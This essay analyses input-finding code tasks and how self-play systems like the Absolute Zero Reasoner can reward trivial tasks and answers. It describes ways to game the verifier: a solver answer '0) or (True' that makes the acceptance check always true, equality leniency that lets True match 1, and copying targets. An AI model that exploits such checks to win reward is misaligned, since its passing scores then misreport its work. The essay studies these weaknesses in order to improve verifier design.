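# Trivial answers and proposer incentives in tasks that ask for an input given an output

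## Input-finding tasks and the self-play loop that uses them

In an input-finding task, or abduction task, the solver receives a computer program and an output and must find an input on which the program produces that output. Researchers use these tasks to test whether language models understand code and to train them, since a computer can check any answer by running the program on it. Usually more than one input works and the checker accepts them all, so a model can answer some tasks without working out what the program does. In some training systems a model also writes the tasks, and its reward depends on how often attempts to solve them succeed, so it matters a good deal whether tasks with easy answers earn a reward.

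Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, a benchmark of code understanding, give a small function that removes letters from the end of a string. Slightly shortened, it reads:

```python
def f(string):
    string_x = string.rstrip("a")
    return string_x.rstrip("e")
```

The first line of the body removes every "a" at the end of the string, and the second then removes every "e" at the end. The string "xxxxaaee" doesn't end in "a", so the function removes only the two e's and returns "xxxxaa".

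A program p takes an input i and returns an output o, so o = p(i). The triplet (p, i, o) allows three questions, depending on which part the questioner hides.

In a *deduction* task, the solver must find the output, such as what f returns for "xxxxaaee". Following the code line by line gives the answer, though GPT-4 wrongly answered "xxxx" in 2024.

In an *abduction* task, the model must find an input that makes a function return a given output. Asked for a string for which f returns "xxxxaa", GPT-4 answered "xxxxaae", which is correct even though the original input had one more "e". Repeating the output would be wrong, because f would strip its last two letters and return "xxxx".

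In *induction*, the model sees a few of a hidden program's input-output pairs, such as "xxxxaaee" → "xxxxaa", "bee" → "b" and "tea" → "t", and has to write a function that fits them and some further pairs it has not seen.

An input that a program maps to a given output is a preimage of that output, and the preimage set is all such inputs, {i : p(i) = o}. For the function above and the output "xxxxaa", the set contains every string that starts with "xxxxaa", continues with one or more e's and ends with any number of a's, including none. The set is infinite, but a string picked blindly is very unlikely to be in it. Most everyday programs are many-to-one, meaning that they return the same output for several inputs. For example, sorting a list discards its original order, and adding up numbers discards the individual numbers. An abduction task may therefore have a handful of right answers or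 infinitely many, while a deduction task on a deterministic program has only one.

### From puzzles to a benchmark

*Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021) uses the format in its simplest form. Each puzzle is a short Python function, and the goal is to find an input that makes it return True. The answer to one puzzle is a string that gives "Hello world" when reversed and joined to "world". Another puzzle takes a list of moves and returns True if they solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which the reference solution does in 255 moves. The answer to a third is a non-trivial factor of a 60-digit number. The first dataset had 397 puzzles.

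The puzzles were attractive because they need no answer key, since the function itself tests each answer and accepts any correct solution. Schuster and colleagues also point out that, with a limit on checking time, deciding whether a puzzle has a solution is NP-complete. This means that checking an answer is quick, but finding one can be as hard as solving any problem whose answers are quick to check.

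Any input-finding task can be converted into a puzzle of this kind. Given p and o, we can define a function q(i) that returns True exactly when p(i) = o, so the inputs that solve q are the preimages of o under p. The two formats are therefore formally equally expressive, but in practice they differ in how the target is chosen. A person who writes a puzzle decides what must hold for the function to return True, and can make that condition hard to meet. Schuster and colleagues also tried small integers and common strings on each puzzle to catch those that were easy to guess. In the later format, the target output is whatever the program returned on some input, and nobody chose it for being hard to reach.

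To build CRUXEval, Gu and colleagues prompted Code Llama 34B, an open code model, with the names of 69 functions from Python's standard library to generate about 102,000 functions with test inputs. They ran the code to get the outputs, filtered for short programs that a good programmer could follow without notes, and sampled 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines. Each function yields one output-prediction task and one input-prediction task. An input prediction passes if running the function on it returns the listed output.

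Gu and colleagues describe the input-prediction half of their benchmark as the first benchmark of that ability, which is fair if puzzles whose target output is always True are excluded. They expected the two halves to test rather different abilities, with output prediction requiring a model to follow execution and input prediction requiring a higher-level grasp of what the code is for. But models that did well on one half mostly did well on the other. GPT-4, the best model they tested, scored 75% on inputs and 81% on outputs when it reasoned step by step.

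Those scores are old. *Codoku* (2026) reports a pilot in which GLM 5.2, running as a coding agent, solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, each within five minutes. But an agent can run the program, so it can find an input by trial and error. The task is harder for a model that can't run code. In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025), which tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 among others, average success at input prediction fell from 65.56% on low-complexity problems to 28.20% on high-complexity ones. Models normally have no interpreter when they are trained on input-finding tasks. CRUXEval is also still used to measure the effects of such training. *More* (2026) tracks its models on the benchmark's input half because that half matches one of the task types they are trained on.

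### How the Absolute Zero Reasoner makes and solves its own tasks

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes an answer, a program checks it, and the training algorithm makes answers that pass more likely in future. This method doesn't need worked solutions for the model to imitate, but it does need problems and reference answers, which people have usually supplied. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to the model as well. In its system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), a single language model writes tasks as the proposer and answers them as the solver. In an input-finding task, the solver is given a program and a target output and must find an input that produces that output. Ordinary code checks the answer by running the program on the solver's input and comparing the result with the target. Training maximises the expected sum of the proposer's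 reward and a weighted solver's reward.

Zhao and colleagues started AZR with one example triplet, whose program is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. They note that the model could have started without it. Before any training, the model writes enough valid triplets to fill four batches, and these are the first entries in the task buffers, which store past tasks. Each of the three task types has its own buffer. The deduction and abduction buffers begin with the same triplets, but their contents later differ.

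An iteration on input-finding tasks begins with the proposer. Its prompt contains K = 6 past triplets, drawn uniformly at random from the abduction buffer, and an instruction to write something different that requires long, multi-step reasoning. The model replies with a program p and an input i, and Python runs p(i) to get the output o. If the program passes a few basic validity checks, the triplet is complete.

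Writing an input-finding task is far easier than solving one, because the proposer picks an input and has the interpreter run the program on it, and never has to reason backwards from the output. Every task therefore has at least one solution, the proposer's own input, even if no solver ever finds it.

Two lines in the published prompts for abduction and deduction tasks look swapped. The abduction prompt opens by asking for a program that demands deep reasoning to get from an output back to an input, but its evaluation criteria mention the difficulty of predicting the *output*. The deduction prompt mentions the difficulty of predicting the *input*. A proposer that followed the abduction criteria exactly would aim for programs that are hard to run forwards, and those can be very easy to run backwards. For example, a long, tangled computation that ends in True or False may be hard to trace,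 but a guessed input could well produce the required value.

The solver then receives (p, o) without i and is instructed to give "one possible input". Zhao and colleagues show an example with a program that takes a list of numbers and a target, computes running totals, looks for two totals whose difference equals the target, and returns the earlier of the two. Given the output 1, the solver tries the list [1, 2] with target 1, traces the code in its written reasoning, and finds that it fails. After several more attempts, it arrives at [2, −1, 1] with target 1. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2. The last total minus the middle one equals the target, so the program returns the middle total, 1. The proposer had used a different input, but the verifier accepts the solver's input i′ because it tests only whether p(i′) = o.

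One attempt says little about how hard a task is, so AZR samples n = 8 attempts and computes the solve rate, the share that the verifier accepts:

solve rate = (number of accepted attempts) / n

The proposer's reward depends on this number and is zero when the number is 0 or 1. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong but well-formatted answer, and −1 for a badly formatted one.

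Learning to format proposals can take up much of a short training run. Wingard's *reproducing absolute zero* describes a five-day reproduction by a team of three, using a smaller model and only one family of number-theory problems. The proposer's reward stayed negative until about step 180, when the model learned to format its proposals. The reward then rose to zero, which is what a proposer gets for a valid task that the solver always or never solves.

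At the end of the iteration, the training algorithm updates the model on both roles at once. It first converts each reward r into an advantage, (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards for the same role on the same type of task. Two roles and three task types give six baselines, so AZR compares the reward for an abduction proposal only with the rewards for other abduction proposals. The same updated model then proposes and solves tasks in the next iteration.

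The same loop also includes deduction and induction tasks. For deduction, the proposer does the same thing as in abduction, but the solver receives (p, i) and predicts o. For induction, the system takes an existing program from the abduction or deduction buffer, and the proposer writes a set of inputs for it (ten in the published example) and a short message about what the program does. The solver receives the message and half of the input-output pairs, and must write a program that also reproduces the hidden pairs.

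A valid triplet enters its buffer whether or not it earned the proposer any reward. When a batch has too few valid new tasks, the system fills it up with old ones from the buffer. A worthless task can therefore come back later, either as an example in the proposer's prompt or as an exercise for the solver.

### A program that accepts everything

One of the abduction proposals that Zhao and colleagues print among their sample outputs is easier than it looks. The model presents it as a puzzle about reconstructing a matrix from a jumbled list, and writes dozens of lines of code with zigzag filling patterns. But the result depends only on the length of the list. The recorded input has twenty items and produces a list of sixteen numbers, and any other twenty items, even all zeros, would produce the same output. The solver still has to notice this and work out the length (sixteen, the obvious guess,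 fails), but most of what the task appears to require has no bearing on the answer.

Taken to its limit, the same defect gives a constant program:

```python
def f(x):
    return 0
```

Suppose the proposer submits this with the input 7. Python runs it and records the output 0. The program raises no error, uses no forbidden module and returns the same output every time, so the triplet is valid. The solver has to find an input for which f returns 0. It can answer 7, 12, "hello" or an empty list, because the preimage set is every valid input and the verifier accepts any of them. If all eight attempts succeed, the proposer gets no reward for the task, but the triplet still goes into the buffer.

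## When any input that reproduces the output is a correct answer

The verifier is working as intended when it accepts "hello" for the constant program, since it tests only whether the solver's input i′ satisfies p(i′) = o. Zhao and colleagues compare outputs rather than inputs because a program need not be bijective. A bijective program gives each input a different output and can produce every possible output. Only the first property matters here, because the proposer's own input already produces o.

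If a program adds up a list and the proposer runs it on [3, 4, 5], the output is 12, but [12], [6, 6] and [5, 4, 3] also add up to 12. A verifier that compared inputs would mark all three wrong. Reasoning about the program would not help the solver find the proposer's list, because the sum doesn't determine which numbers went into it. Even if the solver knew that the list contained only positive whole numbers, it would face 2¹¹ = 2,048 candidates (a row of twelve 1s has eleven gaps, and each gap either starts a new number or doesn't). Training on such a reward could only teach the solver which lists proposers tend to write, and in AZR, where one model plays both roles, those would be the model's own habits.

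Some benchmarks accept only the recorded input. Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) graded answers this way in *CodeSense*, a benchmark built from real software projects. The best model, Claude 3.5, got only about 12% on input prediction for small functions, and they concluded that models are even worse at reasoning backwards through code than forwards. They may be right, but the 12% is weak evidence for it, because a different input that reproduced the output was marked wrong. In their opening example, which asks for a test input that makes a program reach a dangerous line, they give 120, but any whole number from 100 to 150 would work. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* avoids the problem by executing the predictions, and notes that most earlier work compared strings.

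Programming contests raise the same difficulty with outputs, because some problems allow several correct ones. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a system that writes contest programs, used human solutions to find these problems. For example, a problem counted as having several answers if correct human programs gave at least five different outputs on one test. The judging program still accepted only the output that most human solutions gave, which, according to the paper, can underestimate the model.

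### Finding an input and recovering the input

Finding an input that produces an output is different from identifying the input that did produce it. An engineer who wants to reproduce a crash can use any input that triggers it. But if the engineer needs to know which customer's order crashed the server last night, a different order that would also have crashed it is a wrong answer.

AZR's prompts mostly ask for any working input. The solver's prompt asks for "one possible input", and the proposer's prompt explains that a test subject will have to come up with any input that gives the same output. But the solver's instructions also ask for a possible input "that produced the output", in the past tense, and one figure caption describes the solver as trying to infer the original input. The prompt in *CodeCrash* (2025), a study of how misleading text in code affects models, is clearer because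 it warns that there may be multiple answers and asks for only one.

The name "abduction" adds to the confusion. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the word for reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it, and many later philosophers have treated it as inference to the best explanation. On that reading, a hypothesis has to do more than account for the facts. A burst water main would account for a wet street, but it is a poor explanation after a night of rain, because rain accounts for it equally well and was far more likely to begin with.

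The same point holds for programs, and a little probability makes it exact. Let P(i) be the probability, before anyone sees the output, that i was the input. After seeing o, the probability becomes

P(i | o) = P(i) / Σ P(j), where the sum runs over all j with p(j) = o,

if p(i) = o, and zero otherwise. The program settles which inputs remain possible. It can't rank them, because a deterministic program produces o from every one of them with certainty. The ranking comes entirely from P, which describes how people or models choose inputs. If all 2,048 lists in the example above were equally likely, a perfect reasoner would recover the original once in 2,048 attempts. A score based on exact matching therefore mixes two abilities, understanding the program and knowing what inputs its author tends to pick.

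Zhao and colleagues define their abduction task as inferring "a plausible input", and *Unveiling the Magic of Code Reasoning through Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment* (2025) also classes input prediction as abductive reasoning. But AZR's verifier checks only whether the proposed input produces the given output, not whether it is plausible. This makes the task more like solving an equation than diagnosing an illness, and a model could become very good at it without getting any better at judging which of several explanations is most likely.

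### Three conditions

Accepting any working input seems legitimate when three conditions hold:

1. The question is existential, meaning that it asks for some input with the required property and not for a particular one.
2. The program itself enforces every requirement on the input.
3. A cheap guess rarely works.

The verifier accepts wrong answers if the question is meant to ask for the original input, or if the program fails to enforce a requirement. When a solver can succeed by guessing, the accepted answers are correct but are not evidence that the solver understood the program.

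AZR's running-totals task, where the solver answered with the list [2, −1, 1] and the target 1, does well on all three. In outline, the program is:

```python
def f(numbers, target):
    totals = running_totals(numbers)
    for i in range(len(totals)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(totals)):
            if totals[j] - totals[i] == target:
                return totals[i]
```

The solver had to make this program return 1. That output doesn't identify the proposer's own input, so the only sensible task is to find some input that produces it. The program treats negative numbers like any others, so the solver's −1 is valid even if the proposer had only positive lists in mind.

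Guessing rarely works either. Suppose a guesser fills in a two-number list [a, b] and a target with random digits from 0 to 9. The running totals are a and a + b, which differ by b, so the program returns 1 only if a is 1 and b equals the target. Ten of the 1,000 combinations, or 1%, satisfy this.

The calculation also shows that for any output o and any target t, the list [o, t] reproduces the output. Finding this pattern shows an understanding of the program, so it would be unreasonable to withhold the reward because the solver skipped the search. Zhao and colleagues' solver missed the pattern, wrote that no simple example seemed to work, and moved on to three numbers, although [1, 1] with target 1 would have worked.

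### Requirements that the program leaves out

A verifier checks only the requirements written into it. The factoring puzzle from Schuster and colleagues, for example, returns True only if 1 < d < n and d divides n. Without the bounds on d, 1 would be a correct answer to a problem that otherwise takes serious number theory.

A Python function can declare that it takes a list of numbers, but Python doesn't enforce the declaration. Schuster and colleagues therefore added type checks to their puzzles. AZR's published checking code has no type checks, so in its matrix-reconstruction task, where only the length of the list matters, a twenty-letter word would work as well as a list of twenty numbers.

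A task is also trivial when the program returns an ordinary value for bad inputs and that value is the target. Zhao and colleagues tested their trained 14-billion-parameter coder model on two hand-made "vibe check" tasks. One encodes a well-known logic puzzle in which one person knows the sum of two hidden numbers and another knows their product. The program returns True for the pair (4, 13) and False for everything else, including pairs outside the permitted range and inputs that aren't whole numbers. The model received the target True, which a blind guess among the 2,352 permitted pairs is unlikely to produce. If the target had been False, (0, 0) or a pair of strings would have been correct.

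### Sudoku as an input-finding task

The other hand-made task is a Sudoku, and its program raises an error when the input is bad. Condensed, it reads:

```python
def f(board):
    if has_blanks(board) or not is_valid(board):
        raise ValueError("Invalid board")
    masked = copy.deepcopy(board)
    for row, col in random.sample(ALL_CELLS, 51):
        masked[row][col] = "."
    return masked
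```

The program takes a finished Sudoku board and blanks out 51 of its 81 cells. The solver sees the resulting board, with thirty digits left, and has to supply a finished board that could have produced it, which amounts to solving the puzzle. The code enforces all the rules of Sudoku, so if the solver repeats a digit in a row, column or box, or leaves a cell empty, the program stops with an error and returns nothing to match the target. If the thirty digits allow more than one completion, each is a genuine solution and should pass. Random guessing is hopeless, since there are 9⁵¹ ways to fill the blanks.

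The design enforces its requirements well, but AZR's rule can't grade the task because the program chooses which cells to blank at random. If the verifier ran the program on a correct board, it would almost certainly blank a different set of cells, and the comparison with the target would fail. There are about 1.4 × 10²² ways to choose 51 cells from 81, so a correct answer would pass about once in that many runs. AZR would have rejected this task from its own proposer, because it bans Python's `random` module and rejects any program whose outputs differ between two runs. Listing the blanked cells in the program would fix the task.

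The model solved the Sudoku, but we can infer little about its reasoning from that. Its written answer contains no cell-by-cell deduction. Instead, the model presents a complete board, confirms that it is valid, and argues that because the masking is random, the board can be assumed to give the right output. The board is also the solution to the example puzzle in Wikipedia's article on Sudoku, which the model may well have seen in training. The answer to the two-number puzzle, 4 and 13, is equally well known, and the model states it without showing how it narrowed down the candidates. Recalling a known solution is another easy way to answer such tasks, and a test based on random guesses would not detect it.

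### How strict the comparison is

In AZR's code, the acceptance rule takes up one line:

```python
{gold_output} == f({agent_input})
```

The system puts the stored output on the left of a comparison and the solver's answer on the right, and Python evaluates it. Python treats `True`, `1` and `1.0` as equal, even inside lists, so `[True, 2.0]` equals `[1, 2]`. Zhao and colleagues describe their comparison for output prediction as "type-aware", but the code they print for both tasks uses plain `==`, which ignores these type differences.

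Some of the leniency in Python's equality test is useful. Two sets with the same members are equal whatever order Python prints them in, whereas a comparison of the printed text could reject a correct answer. A solver whose input gives 2.0 when the target is 2 has also usually found a sound answer. Problems arise when a program returns different types on different paths. Suppose a program returns True at once for an empty list and otherwise does a long calculation that ends in a count. If the target is a count of 1, the solver can submit the empty list and skip the calculation, because Python treats True as equal to 1. A verifier that also compared types would reject that answer.

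The printed template has a more serious weakness, because it inserts the solver's answer as program text. The answer `0) or (True` closes the bracket early and turns the line into a condition that is true whatever f(0) returns. Zhao and colleagues report no answer of this kind, but reinforcement learning would reward one if it appeared. A verifier can prevent this by rejecting any answer that doesn't parse as a value before running anything.

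### Alternatives to accepting any working input

When each output comes from only one input, exact match accepts the same answers as a rule that accepts any input reproducing the output. For example, if a program reverses a string, only "hello" gives "olleh". When several inputs give the same output, exact match rejects correct answers.

A verifier could instead require one canonical preimage, such as the shortest string, with ties broken alphabetically. The solver could then work out the answer from the program and the output, without guessing at the proposer's habits. But the verifier would have to make sure that no smaller input works. For the function that strips a's and then e's, the shortest preimage of "xxxxaa" is "xxxxaae". A person can see this from the code, but a brute-force verifier would have to run the function on more than 300 million shorter strings, even if it considered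 only lower-case letters. One extra letter would multiply the work by about 26.

Schuster and colleagues found an easier way to pose optimisation problems as puzzles. They solve the problem themselves, use their solution to set a bound, and accept any answer that meets it. A self-play system could similarly accept any working input no longer than the proposer's. The proposer's input would guarantee that a solution exists, and the verifier would need only one extra comparison. This would rule out long, padded answers, but short guesses that work would still pass.

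Added constraints can shrink the preimage set much further. If the list that sums to 12 must consist of four different positive whole numbers, only {1, 2, 3, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 5} remain, which makes 48 lists when order counts. The program can enforce this with a check that raises an error, as in the Sudoku task, so the acceptance rule doesn't need to change. Adding constraints looks like the best alternative when a person writes the tasks, but a model that writes the tasks also has to write the constraints, and it can write ones that exclude almost nothing.

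The last option is to ask for several distinct preimages. One of Schuster and colleagues' puzzles, about square numbers that contain every digit, requires all 174 answers, so finding one by luck is not enough. But in many programs, one preimage makes others easy to find. Anyone who has found "xxxxaae" can keep adding e's to get more. It is also impossible to give several preimages when only one exists, and checking that a set is complete requires knowing how many there are.

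None of these rules makes the constant program a useful task. Requiring an exact match makes it unsolvable, because the output 0 gives no clue that the proposer's input was 7. If the verifier requires a short input, the solver can submit an empty list, and if it requires five inputs, the solver can submit the numbers one to five. Constraints help only if they are hard to satisfy, in which case satisfying them is the real task and the constant program adds nothing to it.

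## What makes an answer trivial: measuring how easily an output can be hit

Every valid input hits the constant program's target. Other targets are hit only some of the time, and a probability measures how often. Let q be a distribution over inputs, fixed without reading the program. The *guess rate* of a task with program p and target output o is the probability that a random input x from q produces the target:

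g = Pr[p(x) = o], with x drawn from q

So g is the total probability of the preimage set under q. Converting g to bits, −log₂ g, is often convenient. Hitting a 5-bit target by luck is as unlikely as correctly calling five coin tosses in a row, and the bits add when a target has independent parts.

A guesser may have several tries. Each independent draw misses with probability 1 − g, so the chance of at least one hit in k tries is

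1 − (1 − g)ᵏ

The table applies both formulas to a few small programs, with k = 8 because AZR samples eight attempts per task.

| Program and target | Distribution q | Guess rate | Bits | At least one hit in 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 0; target 0 | Any inputs | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Parity of a whole number; target "odd" | Uniform over 0 to 99 | 1/2 | 1 | 99.6% |
| Length of a string modulo 10; target 7 | Random strings, lengths uniform over 0 to 99 | 1/10 | 3.3 | 57% |
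| AZR's running-totals program; target 1 | Two-number list and a target, all random digits | 1/100 | 6.6 | 7.7% |
| Sorts a list; target [1, 2, 3] | Lists of three random digits | 6/1,000 | 7.4 | 4.7% |

The formula for k tries assumes independent draws, so it can underestimate or overestimate a solver's chance of success. If the input is a single Boolean and only one value works, at least one of two independent draws is right 75% of the time, but a solver that tries True and then False always succeeds. The formula overestimates the chance when attempts resemble each other, as a language model's often do. If all eight samples propose the empty list, the model has tried only one input.

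A solver can also try many inputs before submitting an answer. Zhao and colleagues found that AZR's responses lengthened most on abduction tasks during training, because the model kept testing inputs until the output matched. With ten such tests, a solver would find an answer to the string-length task 65% of the time. But unlike a blind guess, each test requires a model without an interpreter to trace the program, so trial and error on a complicated program is a series of deduction tasks.

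### The choice of distribution

A guess rate means little unless we know q. The string-length task has a guess rate of exactly 1/10 only because the lengths from 0 to 99 cover each remainder equally often. If the lengths run from 1 to 12, the targets 1 and 2 each have a guess rate of 1/6 and the others 1/12. Similarly, in the parity task, if q is uniform over the 25 primes below 100, the target "even" has a guess rate of 1/25, since only 2 is even.

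In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) had models write programming puzzles and tested each puzzle on a fixed list of simple inputs. For whole numbers they used −10 to 100, for strings eight short ones such as "cat" and "foo", and for lists every combination of up to three items from a small set. If we treat the string list as q, the string-length program has a guess rate of 5/8 for the target 3, because five of the eight strings have three letters. For the target 7 it is zero, although any seven-letter word would work.

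The factoring puzzle from Schuster and colleagues is a more extreme case. Its 60-digit number is the product of two primes, so a uniform guess among smaller numbers succeeds about twice in 10⁵⁹ tries, or 195 bits. But the number equals (2⁸⁹ − 1)(2¹⁰⁷ − 1), and both factors are Mersenne primes, the well-known primes that are one less than a power of two. A uniform guess among the twelve smallest Mersenne primes succeeds one time in six, or 2.6 bits.

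For training, the most relevant q would be the distribution of inputs the solver would write if given the target but not the program. A uniform distribution takes less compute to sample, but it can badly underestimate how often a model trained on a lot of text would guess an input that works.

Some evidence from science benchmarks suggests that the type of answer matters. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) measures how often models take shortcuts instead of solving the problem. The rate ranged from 16% on PHYBench, a set of physics problems, to 42% on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the order, because PHYBench is among the hardest of the benchmarks. One possible explanation is that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas, though the paper calls the pattern suggestive, not causal. Weaker models took shortcuts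 more often when they were stuck, but stronger models' shortcuts more often produced an answer that counted as correct, perhaps because stronger models make better guesses.

The target matters as much as the distribution. In Zhao and colleagues' sum-and-product puzzle, with q uniform over the 2,352 permitted pairs, the target True scores 11.2 bits and the target False scores close to 0.

In self-play the target is whatever the program returned on the proposer's input, so common outputs tend to become targets. Suppose the proposer also draws its input from q, and write g(o) for the guess rate of output o. Each output then becomes the target with probability g(o), and the average guess rate is

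Σ g(o)², summed over all outputs o

For the sum-and-product program this is 99.9%. The average number of bits equals the entropy of the output, which can't exceed log₂ of the number of possible outputs. A program that returns True or False therefore averages at most one bit, however long it runs. A proposer can exceed this limit only by choosing unusual inputs on purpose.

### Many answers are not the same as easy answers

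Counting preimages can be a misleading way to measure triviality. Suppose a program sorts a list and the target is [1, 2, 3]. Sorting only reorders a list, so exactly six inputs work, one for each order of the three numbers. The task is trivial because one of those inputs is the target itself, which a solver can copy without knowing what sorting is.

Now suppose n is the product of three different large primes a, b and c, and the task is to find a proper factor of n, meaning a factor other than 1 and n. Again exactly six answers work: a, b, c, ab, ac and bc. But finding one is hard enough that Schuster and colleagues (2021) listed factoring among the longstanding open problems in their dataset.

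A longer sorting task shows that the number of preimages has little to do with how easy a target is to hit. If the target is the sorted list of all ten digits, the number of preimages rises from six to 3,628,800, but the chance that a random list of ten digits is correct falls to 0.04%, because there are ten billion such lists. The solver can still answer by copying the target.

A task with only one correct input can still be easy. Haluptzok and colleagues print a generated puzzle in which the solver must find a whole number c such that c + 50000 equals 174653. The only answer is 124653. None of their test inputs is close to it, but a solver can find it with one subtraction.

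### Four sources of triviality

In the simplest case, the output doesn't depend on the input. The program may still appear to do a lot of computation, as in AZR's matrix puzzle, where only the length of the list affected the result. Haluptzok and colleagues examined some generated puzzles by hand and found input variables that the code never used. They also show a puzzle from their smallest model that checks whether every character of a string occurs in that string, which is true of any string.

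An output with few possible values can also be easy to guess, even if it depends on every part of the input. Adding 1 to any number in a list changes the parity of the sum, so every number matters. But half of all lists have an even sum, so a solver that ignores the numbers will be right half the time. Remainders, small counts and comparisons have the same weakness.

Another shortcut is to submit a default or copied value. Copying the target works for every program that leaves its own outputs unchanged, meaning p(p(x)) = p(x) for all x. Since the target is o = p(i), running the program on it gives p(o) = p(p(i)) = p(i) = o. Sorting, removing duplicates, converting text to lower case and taking absolute values all have this property. The identity function, AZR's one seed program, is the simplest example. CRUXEval's letter-stripping function lacks the property, which is why copying "xxxxaa"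 fails there.

Extra code doesn't necessarily block copying. In an experiment they later dropped, Zhao and colleagues made the proposer build new programs on top of old ones, hoping that difficulty would accumulate. The model often wrote an outer program that returned the inner program's result unchanged, so the new task was no harder than the old one.

Defaults are values such as 0, the empty string or the empty list, which many programs handle as a special case in their first line. Copying also helps on nontrivial puzzles. Schuster and colleagues built a solver that searches through possible programs, and gave it rules for copying constants and arguments from the puzzle because solutions often reuse them.

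Finally, the answer may be written in the code. One puzzle that Haluptzok and colleagues print, from OpenAI's Codex model, is in essence:

```python
def f(brackets, pairs="[](<[{)>}]"):
    return brackets == pairs[::-1]
```

The notation `[::-1]` reverses a string, so the solver only has to write the ten characters backwards. Zhao and colleagues saw a more direct version of this problem in AZR, where variables defined outside the function sometimes revealed the answer.

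The guess rate detects some of these sources better than others. Random inputs expose programs that ignore their input or have few outputs, and they expose defaults if q includes them, but they usually miss copying. The test lists of Haluptzok and colleagues contain only numbers from −3 to 3, so they would hit the sorting target [1, 2, 3] but not [4, 7, 9], which is just as easy to hit by copying. To catch copying, q has to give some weight to the target itself.

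No choice of q reliably detects an answer written in the code, because q is fixed without reading the program. The bracket puzzle uses eight different characters, so a random ten-character string made from them has a 1 in 8¹⁰ chance of matching, which is equivalent to 30 bits. By that measure, the puzzle looks far harder than AZR's running-totals task. A low guess rate under a simple q therefore doesn't show that a task requires reasoning, although a high one does show that the task is trivial.

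### Programs that are easy to run and hard to reverse

At the opposite extreme, the solver has neither a shortcut nor a workable method. Suppose a program multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1, and the proposer runs it on two enormous primes. The multiplication takes an instant, but the solver has to factor the product.

Cryptographers call a function *one-way* if it is quick to compute but no efficient algorithm can find preimages for it, except with negligible probability. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a study of what learners with limited computing power can extract from data, use the standard definition. Let x be a uniformly random string of n bits. For every efficient algorithm A, which may use randomness,

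Pr[A(f(x)) ∈ f⁻¹(f(x))] < negl(n)

Here f⁻¹(f(x)) is the set of all inputs that produce the output f(x), and negl(n) is a quantity that eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c. The algorithm succeeds if it finds any input in that set, and AZR's verifier applies the same rule. Finzi and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist, as much of modern cryptography does.

The algorithm A is given the function and the output, whereas the guess rate is defined for a guesser who never reads the program. The guess rate therefore can't identify one-way functions. A *permutation* of n-bit strings is a function that gives each string a different n-bit output. Under a uniform q, every permutation has a guess rate of exactly 2⁻ⁿ, whether it is a one-way function or the identity.

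A theorem of Finzi and colleagues describes the difference between running a one-way permutation forwards and backwards. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, apply it to proposers and solvers and quote it in this form:

H_poly(X | Y) − H_poly(Y | X) ≥ c log n

X is a uniformly random n-bit input and Y = f(X) is its output. H_poly(Y | X) is the average surprise, in bits, when the best efficient predictor predicts the output from the input. H_poly(X | Y) is the same quantity for predicting the input from the output. If a predictor assigns probability φ to the correct value, the surprise is log₂(1/φ) bits, just as a guess rate of g corresponds to log₂(1/g) bits.

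The proof is short:

1. Going forwards, the predictor runs f and gives the correct output probability 1, so no surprise remains.
2. Going backwards, the predictor gives the true input some probability φ, which varies with the output.
3. Drawing one input from this predictor is an efficient attempt to reverse f, and its success rate is the average of φ. Since f is one-way, that average is below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough.
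4. The average of log(1/φ) is at least the logarithm of 1 divided by the average of φ, by a standard result called Jensen's inequality. So the backward surprise is at least c log n.

If n = 1,024 is already large enough for c = 3, the gap is at least 30 bits, and a single backward guess has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Liu and colleagues describe the gap as at least proportional to log n. Finzi and colleagues prove a stronger result, which holds for every c, so the gap outgrows any fixed multiple of log n.

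The short form of the inequality is safe for permutations but misleading for many-to-one programs. For the constant program, the output reveals nothing about the input, so H_poly(X | Y) is about n bits, while H_poly(Y | X) is about zero. The difference is about as large as it can be, although the task is trivial. The reason is that H_poly(X | Y) measures how hard it is to predict the original input, and the solver needs only some input that works. Finzi and colleagues' full statement has two more terms:

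H_poly(X | Y) + H_poly(Y) > H_poly(Y | X) + H_poly(X) + c log n

For a permutation, H_poly(X) and H_poly(Y) are both about n, so they cancel. For the constant program, H_poly(X) is about n and H_poly(Y) is about zero, so without the c log n term the two sides are nearly equal and the apparent gap disappears.

Finzi and colleagues also tested the asymmetry on a simple program. It starts from a ring of cells that each hold 0 or 1, and applies an update called rule 30 eight times:

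```python
def f(cells):
    n = len(cells)
    for _ in range(8):
        cells = [cells[i-1] ^ (cells[i] | cells[(i+1) % n])
                 for i in range(n)]
    return cells
```

In each step, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1 and both the cell and its right neighbour are 0, or if its left neighbour is 0 and at least one of the other two is 1. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the final row from the first and the first row from the final. The models reached the lowest possible prediction error when predicting the final row, but stayed above it when predicting the first row as the ring grew. AZR bans Python's hashing module, which contains functions designed to be hard to reverse, but this program needs no modules.

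Finzi and colleagues call the function a conjectured one-way function, but it runs for only eight steps, and a computer can reverse it. Flipping a cell in the first row always flips the final cell eight places to its right, whatever the cells in between contain. A computer can therefore guess sixteen adjacent cells, work out the others one at a time, and check that the ring closes. There are only 65,536 guesses to try. The experiment is still relevant to self-play because it shows that a trained model can fail to learn a reversal that a short search would find. Haluptzok and colleagues discuss a similar generated puzzle, which asks, roughly, how many times one must multiply a number by 252,533, keeping only the remainder after division by 33,554,393, to reach a given value. Large versions of this problem, the discrete logarithm, protect real cryptographic systems. A simple loop solves this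 one, but a solver without an interpreter can't run it.

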